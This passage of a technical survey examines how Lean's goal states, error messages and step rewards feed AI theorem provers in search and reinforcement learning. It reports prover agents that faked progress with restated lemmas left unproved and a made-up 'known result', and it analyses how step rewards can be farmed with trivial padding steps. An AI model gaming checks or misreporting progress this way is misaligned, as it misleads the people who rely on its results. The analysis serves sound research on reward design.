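New states become rarer as the tree grows, so a branch that yielded many early on may stop yielding them. RMaxTS therefore gives older results less weight. A visit made k visits ago adds only 0.99^k to N, and its reward is scaled by the same factor in W, so a result's weight halves about every 69 visits. If the first 200 visits to a branch all found new states and the next 200 found none, the plain average would still be 0.5, but the discounted average would be 0.12, and the search would soon favor other branches.

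Novelty is a rough substitute for progress, but it has two practical advantages. The training system can tell from Lean's output whether a state is new, whereas it can only guess how far the state is from a proof. The novelty reward also discourages a model from writing nearly the same proof repeatedly, which is a common way to fail on a theorem. Tactics that Lean rejects add no nodes, so they receive no reward.

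A new state can be useless for the proof. In the running example, `left` and `right` both lead to new states, so both receive the novelty reward of 1. A prover could keep collecting the reward forever by proving 1 = 1, then 2 = 2, and adding each fact to its hypotheses. This matters less than it would in training, because the reward only determines where the search resumes. It never changes the model's parameters, so the model can't learn to exploit it.

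### How much the reported states helped

The search made no difference at small budgets and a moderate one at large budgets. These are the shares of miniF2F test problems solved by the fully trained model, with and without RMaxTS:

| Proofs written per problem | Independent attempts | RMaxTS |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 4 × 6,400 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 16 × 6,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

The final gain of 2.5 points amounts to six of the 244 problems, with each method generating about 100,000 proofs per problem. The best published score, 63.5%, used twice as many proofs and mixed two styles of prompt. On ProofNet's test problems, the search solved slightly fewer at 3,200 attempts (21.5% against 22.0%) and more at 4 × 6,400 (25.3% against 23.7%).

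The scores themselves are now history, since Leanstral 1.5 has a reported 100% on miniF2F. They are still worth a look because Xin and colleagues also removed parts of the search one at a time, including the state comments:

| Version | 4 × 6,400 | 16 × 6,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no search | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Search without the novelty reward | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| Search without the discount | 58.6% | 60.7% |
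| Search without state comments | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Full RMaxTS | 59.6% | 62.7% |

Without the comments, the score falls by 1.2 points at the smaller budget and 1.6 at the larger one. The 1.6-point drop amounts to four problems and has no reported error margin. At the smaller budget, the reported standard deviations are 0.3 points without the comments and 0.6 with them, so the comments probably do help, but only slightly. Removing any one of the three parts loses more than half of the search's gain over independent attempts, so the parts evidently depend on each other.

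The ablation measures only the value of showing the state to the model. Without the state comments, the program still used Lean's report to find the first error, split the proof into tactics and recognize repeated states. The ablation may also overstate the value of the comments, because the model had trained on proofs that included them, and a model trained without them might have done better when they were missing.

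Reasoning in ordinary language helped more than the state comments did. DeepSeek's researchers had a larger model add explanations to the training proofs, and the prover could then plan in words before each tactic. Without search, at 16 × 6,400 attempts, it solved 60.2% of the problems when it planned this way and 57.4% when it did not.

The reinforcement learning stage gave each whole proof a reward of 0 or 1, with no rewards for individual steps. To avoid batches in which every reward is 0, the researchers selected about 4,500 theorems that the model could already prove some of the time. The model wrote 32 proofs for each theorem, and the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared them. If 8 of the 32 are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the update makes the correct proofs more likely and the others less likely.

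The paper's main text has these attempts start from the theorem's statement, but a figure caption has them start from a partial proof with Lean's goal state attached. In either case, the goal state could only be part of the input, and the reward depended only on the outcome. With 16 × 6,400 attempts and no search, this stage raised the score from 57.4% to 60.2%. Xin and colleagues name a critic for partial proofs as the next step, so that the search would favour promising states over ones that are only new.

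### Repairing a proof from error messages

Later whole-proof models mostly feed Lean's error messages back to the model instead of cutting the proof and inserting a state. In *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), this is part of the standard procedure. The model writes a proof, receives the compiler's messages, repairs the proof and repeats. The repair prompts are simple. In *Prover Agent* (2025), the prompt contains the previous code, the lines with errors, the error messages and a request to fix the errors. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), which uses Goedel-Prover-V2 as its default prover, adds the theorem's statement to the prompt and allows two corrections per pass by default, for up to 32 passes.

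Repair is more flexible than truncation because the model can change any line, including ones that Lean accepted. In the running example it could go back and replace `right` with `left`. Lean's message for the failed last line contains a strong hint (slightly shortened here):

```
type mismatch
  hp
has type
  p
but is expected to have type
  q
```

The last line of the message is the remaining goal. Lean's errors about unsolved goals include whole goal states, as does the error from the failed `rw` in the earlier example. Error text therefore often gives a model the goal at the point of failure, but not the states after the steps that worked. A bare "fail" would give it neither. Even the full message doesn't include `right`, so the model has to infer that a goal it can't prove must have come from an earlier choice.

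Error messages leave out much of the mathematics, but *Compile to Compress* argues that this can be useful in training. Many different broken proofs produce the same message and often need similar repairs, so a model can learn a repair once and apply it to theorems it has never seen. A pass-or-fail verdict puts all broken proofs in one class, which teaches nothing about repairing them. Error messages sort the failures into more classes, but not as many as full goal states, which make almost every failure unique.

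Repair takes a lot of compute, though. *EconProver* (2025) points out that the strongest systems of this kind go through dozens of rounds per problem, and the model has to write a long proof again in each round.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover avoids some of this rewriting by dividing the proof into separate lemmas. In the format that *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes, a tiny theorem could look like this:

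```
lemma two_twos : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  norm_num

lemma two_fours : 4 + 4 = 8 := by
  norm_num

theorem demo3 : (2 + 2) + (2 + 2) = 8 := by
  rw [two_twos, two_fours]
```

A conventional proof would include the two facts inside the theorem. Seed-Prover states them as separate lemmas, which Lean checks individually, so the pass-or-fail results show which parts are finished even if the theorem fails. Seed-Prover can also combine lemmas from different attempts. However, the checks don't show whether a lemma is relevant, and a prover could prove twenty lemmas that turn out to be no use for the theorem.

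*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a model trained to call Lean and other tools while it reasons. The model can send Lean one lemma at a time and receives a structured response. The system stores every lemma that compiles, so the model never has to write it again. The model solved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam exam, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

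### Agents that call Lean as a tool

Most of the leading provers of 2026 are agents that edit Lean files and choose when to run Lean and what to inspect. In *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), one tool shows the goals at a chosen point in the file and another returns errors and warnings. Its developers say that with such tools the model doesn't have to guess the proof state. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used comments to address the same problem.

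Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 in two reinforcement learning environments that provide different feedback. In one, the model submits a proof, gets the compiler's response and tries again. In the other, it edits files and runs commands, and it can query Lean's language server, the program behind the editor display, for goals, errors and types. Mistral AI publishes no separate results for the two environments, so it is unclear which kind of feedback helped more. The company clearly considers access to the language server important, since it trained the first Leanstral specifically to work with lean-lsp-mcp, a popular tool that provides this access.

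Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works on open research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic agent and a more elaborate one, both using the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The basic agent starts from a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model thinks, then edits part of the file, and Lean compiles the result. If there is an error, the model uses Lean's message to guide its next edit. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.

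The elaborate agent can also send unproved goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof or a disproof, or reports failure. One target was a question about sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. In the published example, AlphaProof proved all the lemmas but one. The agent judged the remaining lemma too big, added two smaller ones and rewrote the original to use them. AlphaProof then proved everything in under three minutes.

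This agent attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic agent on the same nine problems, and it solved them all. It cost two to five times as much as the elaborate agent on the hardest ones, but less on most of the others.

The failures show how an agent can appear to make progress without making any. Often it restated the theorem in slightly different words as a helper lemma, then left that lemma's proof as a single `sorry`. The rest of the file compiled, and most of the listed goals were closed. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. In other cases the agent left a lemma unproved because it was supposedly a known result, but the result turned out not to exist. Lean reported the open goals correctly each time, but the number of open goals doesn't show how much work is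 left.

Partial proofs therefore need another kind of grading. In the elaborate agent, a cheaper model compares pairs of partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The program converts these comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess, and develops the highly rated proofs further.

*Goedel-Architect* (2026) uses feedback to repair a proof plan, which is a graph of lemmas. A separate prover with access to the compiler works on each lemma. If the prover stops without a result, it reports what it tried and where the gap seems to be. If it finds a counterexample, it can return a formal proof that the lemma is false. Another model then rewrites the graph, for example by splitting a hard lemma or correcting a false one. Lean checks the disproofs but not the reports of failed attempts.

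At the end of October, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked in *h1* whether such plans are necessary. Their program, also called h1, gives a general language model a Lean file and optional tools, then runs the model until the proof passes an external check or the money runs out. After every edit, the model gets the errors and the open goals. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in a single run per problem.

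The systems differ a good deal in what they pass on from Lean:

| System | What the model gets from Lean |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, one pass | nothing while it writes; pass or fail as the training reward |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with RMaxTS | the goal state where it resumes |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | error text for the whole proof |
| Seed-Prover | verdicts on separate lemmas, and feedback for revision |
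| Seed-Prover 1.5 | structured feedback on one lemma at a time |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent | error text after each change |
| AlphaProof Nexus, elaborate agent | error text, and "proved", "disproved" or "failed" for each goal sent to AlphaProof |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | goals and error text on request |
| Leanstral 1.5 | compiler feedback; as an agent, also goals and types on request |
| h1 | error text and open goals after every edit |

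### Whether stronger models need goal states

The AlphaProof Nexus results suggest that strong models need goal states less. The basic agent solved all nine Erdős problems by writing long stretches of proof and reading error messages, while AlphaProof, which reads the state before every tactic, solved none of them when run alone with its usual tree search. A model that is good enough at mathematics and Lean can apparently predict most intermediate states, or write proofs that don't depend on predicting them exactly.

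But AlphaProof and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ in much more than their feedback. AlphaProof chooses single tactics, while Gemini is a large general model that can plan an argument in words and invent helper lemmas. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the basic agent with two smaller Gemini models, which got the same kind of error messages from Lean but solved none of the nine. This fits the opposite view, that stronger models make better use of what Lean reports, though the smaller models may have lacked the mathematics.

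Moalla and colleagues make several comparisons that keep the language model the same. AxProverBase, another simple agent, makes one round of tool calls and then rewrites the complete proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems. The same model solved 69 in h1, where it makes small edits and sees Lean's response to each one. Goal states can account for only part of this large difference. For instance, 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, which cannot happen in h1 because its files already import all of Mathlib.

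Without library search, the REPL and the language server, h1 solved 49 of the 100 problems instead of 69, and 49 of the FATE-X algebra problems instead of 63. Adding back just the REPL or any one of the search tools recovered most of the loss. Removing any single tool from the full set reduced the number solved by at most four, even when that tool was the language server, which shows goals and definitions on request. h1 still returned the open goals after every edit, so these results don't show how the model would perform without goal states.

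Comparing AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent with h1 comes close to comparing error text alone with error text plus open goals. Both ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same Erdős problems. On the five problems that these two and the elaborate agent all solved at least once, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at a mean cost of $121 per success. Three attempts by the basic agent succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191 per success, and the elaborate agent succeeded 76% of the time at $317. The elaborate agent also solved a sixth problem, about digits in base 3 and base 4, on which all sixteen h1 attempts ended with Lean timing out.

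h1 does better on these figures, but it also has search tools, more detailed instructions and a different way of continuing after a failure. Moalla and colleagues credit its lead over other simple agents to the whole interface and do not test the effect of the open goals separately.

Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Anthropic's larger model Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase, but better in h1, where both had the same budget. This complicates the idea that strong models gain most from feedback, since frequent, cheap feedback seems to have made up for some of the difference in ability. However, Flash also costs less per word, so the same budget buys it more rounds of trial and error, and the comparison can't separate that advantage from the benefit of the feedback.

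A model can also fail to use the feedback it has. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, solved 63 of the 100 FATE-X problems with Opus 4.8 and its ordinary tools. With h1's instructions and Lean tools it solved 73, and the same model in h1 itself solved 83. In Claude Code, the model sometimes stopped before requesting a final check or after the check failed. In h1, a failed check automatically starts another round, which begins with a summary of what the model has proved and what went wrong. Adding such summaries alone increased the number of PutnamBench problems solved by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, from 554 to 598.

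On this evidence, strong models don't need a goal state before every tactic, but they still benefit from being told exactly where a proof failed. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's ablation is still the cleanest test of the states themselves, but it used a 7-billion-parameter model that can't make use of many rounds of feedback from Lean. It would be fairly easy to repeat the ablation with a current agent, using the same model and budget under three conditions. The agent would get only pass or fail in the first, error messages with the goals deleted in the second, and the full feedback in the third. Deleting the goals is essential because ordinary error messages contain many of them.

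## Turning step feedback into a reward

A model can read Lean's messages while it works on a proof, or a training program can convert them into rewards. Most whole-proof models learn from an outcome reward alone. Lean also checks every tactic with almost no extra computation, so several teams tried using the results as rewards in 2025 and 2026. The gains were small, and the running example shows why.

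### How GRPO compares attempts

Most of these experiments use GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's reinforcement learning. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the training program can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO takes the expected reward from the model's other attempts. The model writes a group of proofs of the same theorem, Lean checks them, and each attempt gets an advantage:

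A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the running example and one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.5, and each failed attempt gets −0.5. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt and lowers it for every token in the others. If three of the four had succeeded, each success would get 0.5 and the single failure −1.5, so an attempt with the rarer result has a stronger effect.

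To keep the updates small, the program stops adjusting a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set factor, and it penalizes the model for drifting from its starting version.

Plain GRPO still has the two weaknesses of outcome rewards. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, and every token in an attempt gets the same credit. Step rewards might fix both problems.

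### A reward for every tactic

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, keep the GRPO advantage and add a second term for each tactic. Their program computes it as follows:

1. It splits the proof into tactics, in the order in which the model wrote them, and finds the first one with an error.
2. It counts that tactic and everything after it as failed.
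3. If Lean accepts the whole proof, each tactic scores 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and each tactic from the error on scores −0.1.
4. It subtracts the group's success rate from every score.
5. It adds the result to the GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token.

With one success in four attempts, the success rate is 0.25. The running example then gives these step terms:

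| Attempt | Step term for each tactic |
|---|---|
| `constructor`, `exact hp`, `left`, `exact hp` | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| `constructor`, `exact hp`, `right`, `exact hp` | −0.30, −0.30, −0.30, −0.35 |
| `constructor`, `exact hp`, `exact hp` | −0.30, −0.30, −0.35 |
| `exact hp` | −0.35 |

In the second attempt, the mistake was `right`, but it gets −0.30, the same as the two good steps before it. The last `exact hp` gets the largest penalty, although by then no tactic could have completed the proof.

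The model can still learn to prefer `left`, because the group contains a successful attempt. With the GRPO advantage added, the first token of `left` gets 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, and that of `right` gets −0.5 − 0.30 = −0.80. `constructor` gets 2.25 once and −0.80 twice, for a positive total (before GRPO averages over each attempt's length). But plain GRPO would also favour `left` and `constructor`. Most of the training signal comes from comparing attempts, and Lean's checks of single steps contribute only the difference between −0.30 and −0.35.

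This difference is always 0.05, so it matters most when the other terms are small:

| Successes in four attempts | Accepted step in a failed proof | Failed step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| 2 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| 3 | −0.80 | −0.85 |

If no attempt succeeds, the GRPO advantage is 0 and only the step term remains. The model still learns from the failures, but only to avoid every step it tried, with accepted steps penalized half as strongly as rejected ones. On an easy theorem, a correct step in the only failed attempt gets a penalty of −0.80. Kim and Yun intend to penalize failures on easy theorems more, but this also increases the penalty on the correct steps in those attempts.

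Counting everything after the first error as failed is questionable in Lean. Here the first goal fails and the second doesn't:

```
constructor
· exact rfl
· left
  exact hp
```

Lean reports an error at `exact rfl`, fills the gap with a hidden `sorry` and continues with the second goal, whose proof is correct. The rule still marks `left` and the final `exact hp` as failed. Kim and Yun argue that a language model writes from left to right, so whatever follows an error builds on an invalid beginning. The later text does build on the error, but the second goal doesn't depend on the first. Even so, their experiments support the rule.

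### Results and ablations

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models that write whole proofs without any reasoning in words. One was STP-Lean, a prover trained by self-play, in which a model invents statements and then tries to prove them. The other was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after extra training on 500,000 of STP's proofs. Each model practised on 10,000 problems, with four attempts per problem. The training took less than a day on four GPUs. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, with standard deviations:

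| Model and test set | Attempts | Before | Outcome reward | Outcome and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 32 | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.1 ± 0.8 |
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 64 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 59.2 ± 0.5 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 ± 0.0 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 64 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 32 | 54.9 ± 0.7 | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 0.6 |
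| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 64 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 0.4 |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 ± 0.3 | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 64 | 17.7 ± 0.0 | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The step rewards improved on the outcome reward alone in seven of the eight rows and made no difference in the other. The largest gain, 1.4 points, is three or four of miniF2F's 244 test problems. Several gaps are no larger than the standard deviations. All figures come from the final version of each model, so the standard deviations probably reflect repeated sampling from one trained model, and a second training run might differ by more. Improvement in nearly every row is some evidence of a real effect, but the rows for 32 and 64 attempts are not independent because they test the same models on the same problems.

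Removing parts of the method from STP-Lean's training gave these results:

| Version | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Later steps keep their own verdicts after an error | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| Success rate not subtracted | 56.7 | 57.4 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| −0.1 for accepted and failed steps alike | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
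| −0.5 for failed steps | 57.0 | 59.2 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| Step term on all of a tactic's tokens | 56.3 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Step term on the last token | 56.7 | 57.5 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| Each step also credited with later rewards | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

In the fourth row, accepted and failed steps both score −0.1, so the reward no longer contains any information about where the proof went wrong. Lean only splits the text into tactics, and the step term only adds weight to the first token of each one. On miniF2F, this version still beats the outcome reward alone, by 2.0 points at 32 attempts and 0.8 at 64, so the improvement there may have little to do with whether Lean accepts each step. On ProofNet, distinguishing accepted from failed steps adds about one point, or two of the 186 test problems.

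The first token of a tactic is usually its name, such as `exact` or `left`. Kim and Yun think the reward works best there because the name determines what the step does. This reasoning fits the choice between `left` and `right` better than it fits `use n + 1`, where the hard part is finding the expression after the name.

They also tried different time limits for Lean. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results because it cut off too many correct proofs. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30, perhaps because they favoured shorter proofs. A proof that exceeds the chosen limit of 15 seconds gets a step reward of 0, so it is penalized slightly less than one with an error.

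Kim and Yun acknowledge that the fixed scores are somewhat sensitive to the model and the test set. They couldn't compare them against a learned judge of proof steps, because nobody had labelled enough Lean steps to train one. Their models also don't reason in words before writing a proof, so the results don't show how to reward a long chain of reasoning.

Their own failure case is a longer version of the `right` problem. The first problem of the 2019 IMO is to find all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. `omega` can't handle a statement about an unknown function, so it failed and got the larger penalty. The nine substitutions got the smaller penalty because Lean had accepted them, even though the approach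 could not have worked.

### Rewarding a fall in the number of goals

The goal list offers a richer signal than accepted or rejected, since a program can count how many goals a tactic closes. Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, used this to train ReProver, the step-by-step prover that comes with LeanDojo. Their version is called LeanListener. At each state in a human-written proof, the model proposes eight tactics and Lean runs them. A rejected tactic gets 0. An accepted one gets

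R = 2 × ln(1 + e^((G − G′)/2))

where G is the number of goals before the tactic and G′ the number after. GRPO then compares the tactics with each other, so the program never has to run a proof to the end.

The formula gives 1.95 for closing one goal, 1.39 for leaving the number unchanged and 0.95 for adding one. At the start of the running example, this ranks the tactics badly:

| Tactic for `p ∧ (p ∨ q)` | Goals afterwards | Reward |
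|---|---|---|
| `exact hp` | error | 0 |
| `constructor` | 2 | 0.95 |
| `rw [and_comm]` | 1 | 1.39 |
| `exfalso` | 1 | 1.39 |

`constructor` is the right first step, but it gets a lower reward than swapping the two sides of the "and" or using `exfalso`, which makes the goal unprovable. The formula also gives `left` and `right` the same reward, since both leave one goal.

The training made the model much better at writing tactics that Lean accepts. The share of its top eight tactics that Lean accepted rose from 40.8% to 51.0%, and the share of states with no accepted tactic fell from 12.7% to 7.4%. But the share of theorems it proved rose only from 52.76% to 53.21% on one test set and from 40.86% to 41.11% on a harder one. Rajaee and colleagues report no spread for these figures.

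The clearer benefit was speed. LeanListener proved more theorems in up to 20% less time, and its proofs tended to be shorter. It missed only one of the theorems that ReProver proved in a single step, but it missed more of those that needed several steps. Rajaee and colleagues suggest looking more than one step ahead.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, tried a similar reward on a whole-proof model and got a slightly worse result than without it. Their prover, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reasons in words, submits a proof to Lean, reads any errors and revises. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, and the training method was a variant of GRPO. They compared a plain success-or-failure reward with three additions:

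| Reward | miniF2F, 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| (base model, no further training) | 63.1% |
| Success or failure | 68.4% |
| … plus a term for the number of tactics | 69.2% |
| … plus a term for powerful tactics such as `ring` and `simp` | 68.0% |
| … plus a term for the change in goals | 67.2% |

The term for the change in goals is 1 − (goals after/goals before), or 0 if this is negative. In the successful proof of the running example, the term is 0 for `constructor`, 0.5 for the first `exact hp`, 0 for `left` and 1 for the last `exact hp`, so it gives no reward to `constructor` and `left`, the two steps that required a decision.

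The drop from 68.4% to 67.2% is only three problems, and the table gives no measure of spread, so the reward may be harmless. The one gain is also hard to interpret, because Ji and colleagues write that fewer tactics are better, but their formula, as printed, adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

Ji and colleagues' program adds the extra reward terms only when the whole proof succeeds, so a failed proof gets the same reward whether it broke at the first tactic or the last. The experiment therefore tests whether goal counts help to choose among correct proofs, and provides little evidence about giving partial credit to failed ones. They conclude that the plain reward is sufficient for now, but still consider finer rewards worth exploring.

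### Learning from rejected tactics

Rejected tactics can also serve as bad examples in preference training, which teaches a model to rank one answer above another. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. For a goal state with a better and a worse tactic, the loss has the same form as the one for InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic:

−log σ(β × (r(better) − r(worse)))

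where r is the logarithm of the tactic's probability under the new model minus its logarithm under the old one, σ again turns the difference into a probability, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its old version. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse tactic to the better one.

BFS-Prover, ByteDance's best-first search prover, trains on preference pairs from its own searches. When a search finds a proof, the program takes each state along the proof and pairs the tactic used there with one that the model also proposed but that caused an error. At the goal "p or q", for example, the model learns to prefer `left` to `exact hp`.

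One round of this training raised BFS-Prover's score on miniF2F from 64.58% to 64.98% with 64 searches per problem, and from 70.38% to 70.83% with 2,048, a gain of about one problem in each case. Xin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but their results varied by 3 to 4 points between the best and worst runs. They also sampled the intermediate budgets from the same pool of searches, so the agreement between budgets is weaker evidence than it would be if the searches were independent.

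Rajaee and colleagues also tried preference training, but they ranked any accepted tactic above any rejected one, even if the accepted tactic was not part of a proof. With pairs generated once, before training, ReProver's success rate fell from 52.76% to between 31% and 36%. With fresh pairs generated during training, it fell only to between 50% and 51%. The fresh pairs increased the share of accepted tactics, so the model did learn to prefer them, but it still proved fewer theorems.

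With pairs generated in advance, the average tactic grew from 22 tokens to more than 110. The researchers suspect that accepted tactics in the pairs happened to be longer than rejected ones, and that the model learned to write long tactics. GRPO avoided this problem in their experiments and gave the model more detailed feedback than a yes or no.

Neither set of pairs can teach the model to prefer `left` to `right`, because Lean accepts both. *OptProver* (2026), which adapts an olympiad prover to theorems about optimization, uses a three-level scale instead. Tactics on a completed proof get 2, rejected tactics get 0, and accepted tactics that didn't lead to a proof within the search budget fall in between. Training then ranks the proof's tactic above both other kinds. The reasoning is that an accepted but useless tactic can be worse than an error, because it can use up the whole budget, while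 an error ends the branch at once.

If a search closed the goal with `left` and got stuck after `right`, *OptProver*'s pairs would mark `right` as the worse step. These pairs carry the same risk as the critics trained on failed searches, since `right` may only have needed more search time. *OptProver* deliberately accepts this risk in order to favor steps that have led to a proof over steps that only might.

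### Rewards that a model can farm

A badly designed step reward can do worse than fail to help. Suppose a training program pays 1 point for every goal that the model closes, on top of 1 point for a finished proof. The model can then prove trivial facts, which would also earn novelty rewards in RMaxTS:

```
have h1 : 1 = 1
rfl
have h2 : 2 = 2
rfl
```

In Mathlib, each `have` line opens a new goal, and each `rfl` closes it and earns a point. Repeating this pair 50 times earns 50 points without advancing the proof, whereas a direct proof of the running example closes two goals and earns 3 points in total. As the model gets better at maximizing this reward, it therefore spends fewer of its steps on the theorem.

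This is known as farming the reward, and it happens in other fields too. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress toward a destination, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. The cyclist lost no reward when it rode away from the destination, just as the model loses none when it opens a goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add step rewards safely. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. If a step leads from state s to state s′, the new reward is

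r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward and γ is a discount for later rewards, here taken as 1. Every gain in potential earns a reward, and every loss costs the same amount, so going round in a circle earns nothing. If Φ is minus the number of open goals, each `have` costs 1 point and each `rfl` gives it back.

The guarantee follows from adding up a whole attempt. The intermediate potentials cancel out, and what remains is

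Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

All attempts at a theorem start from the same state. If the potential is also set to 0 whenever an attempt ends, whether it succeeds or fails, the extra reward adds up to the same total for every attempt. It changes when the model gets its reward, but not which attempt earns the most, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues prove this for any potential. Other added rewards can make a worse policy earn the most, unless the designer knows enough about the task to prevent it. Ng and colleagues trace several known failures of step rewards to this problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to describe all changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

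Safety alone doesn't make a potential useful. Counting open goals still penalizes `constructor` and treats `left` and `right` alike. A better potential is the chance that the model will complete the proof from the current state. Suppose the model chooses `left` or `right` with equal probability at "p or q" and otherwise makes no mistakes. The chance is then 50% until it chooses, 100% after `left` and 0 after `right`. In the failed attempt, this puts the blame in the right place:

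| Tactic | Kim and Yun's step term | Change in the chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| `constructor` | −0.30 | 0 |
| `exact hp` | −0.30 | 0 |
| `right` | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| `exact hp` (error) | −0.35 | 0 |

Lean doesn't report this chance, but a program could estimate it by restarting the model many times from each stored state and counting the successes. That takes a lot of computation. The program could also use a trained value estimate, like the one QEDCartographer learns for Rocq. A wrong estimate would slow training, but under the theorem it wouldn't change which policy is best.

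Potential-based rewards also need a training method that credits individual steps. Plain GRPO scores each attempt by its total reward. The potentials add the same amount to every total in the group, so subtracting the group's average removes their effect.

Kim and Yun present their reward as a rough approximation of this kind of shaping and say explicitly that it comes with no guarantee. Their idealized potential rises with every accepted step and drops to 0 at the first error, so it doesn't account for steps that Lean accepts but that lead to a dead end. They also show that the step rewards of any single attempt can be written as differences of a potential, but this is true of any rewards, including the farmable ones. The theorem requires one potential that holds for every attempt. In the running example, `constructor` takes the same starting state to the same resulting state in every attempt,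 yet it scores 1 in the successful attempt and −0.05 in the failed ones, so no such potential exists.

Even so, their reward is hard to exploit with trivial steps, because accepted steps in a failed proof always score below zero. Adding `have h1 : 1 = 1` to a failed attempt only adds another penalty. In a successful proof, though, every padding step gets a positive score, so training could in principle encourage them. Kim and Yun saw no sign of this, as average proof length stayed stable during training.

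Leanabell-Prover-V2's goal reward is closer to the farmable kind, because it rewards closing goals without penalizing opening them. But a model must prove the theorem to get any reward, so farming could only produce bloated proofs. LeanListener's reward would be the easiest to farm if it were summed over a whole attempt, since every accepted tactic earns some reward. But LeanListener scores one step at a time, at states taken from human proofs, so the model can't loop through the same states during training, though LeanListener's bias toward tactics like `exfalso` remains.

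Preference pairs don't let a model collect extra reward this way either, because they compare tactics at one state and no reward accumulates across steps. AlphaProof gives a reward of −1 per tactic, so every detour lowers the total. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 instead gives the model a consistency reward for including the lemmas it had planned.

### Small gains on older models

Reading Lean's feedback helped Leanabell-Prover-V2 more than any of its extra rewards. Its first proofs, before any correction, solved 64.7% of the miniF2F problems within 32 attempts. Letting it read the errors and revise once raised this to 68.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the errors reached 65.5%, so the advantage came from the revision and not from better first proofs. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a revision is also an extra attempt. Still, the 3.7-point gain is more than twice the largest gain that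 Kim and Yun report over the outcome reward.

The models in these experiments are also far behind the best provers of 2026. Kim and Yun's best model solves 59.2% of miniF2F with 64 attempts, while Leanstral 1.5 has a reported 100%. Even among models with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 75.6% with 32 attempts in 2025. Lean's step verdicts are good at catching errors in syntax and the use of tactics, which weak provers make often. Strong provers are more likely to fail by choosing a legal but hopeless approach, as in the IMO problem, and the verdicts mark those steps as correct. The benefit might therefore shrink as models improve, though nobody has tested this directly.

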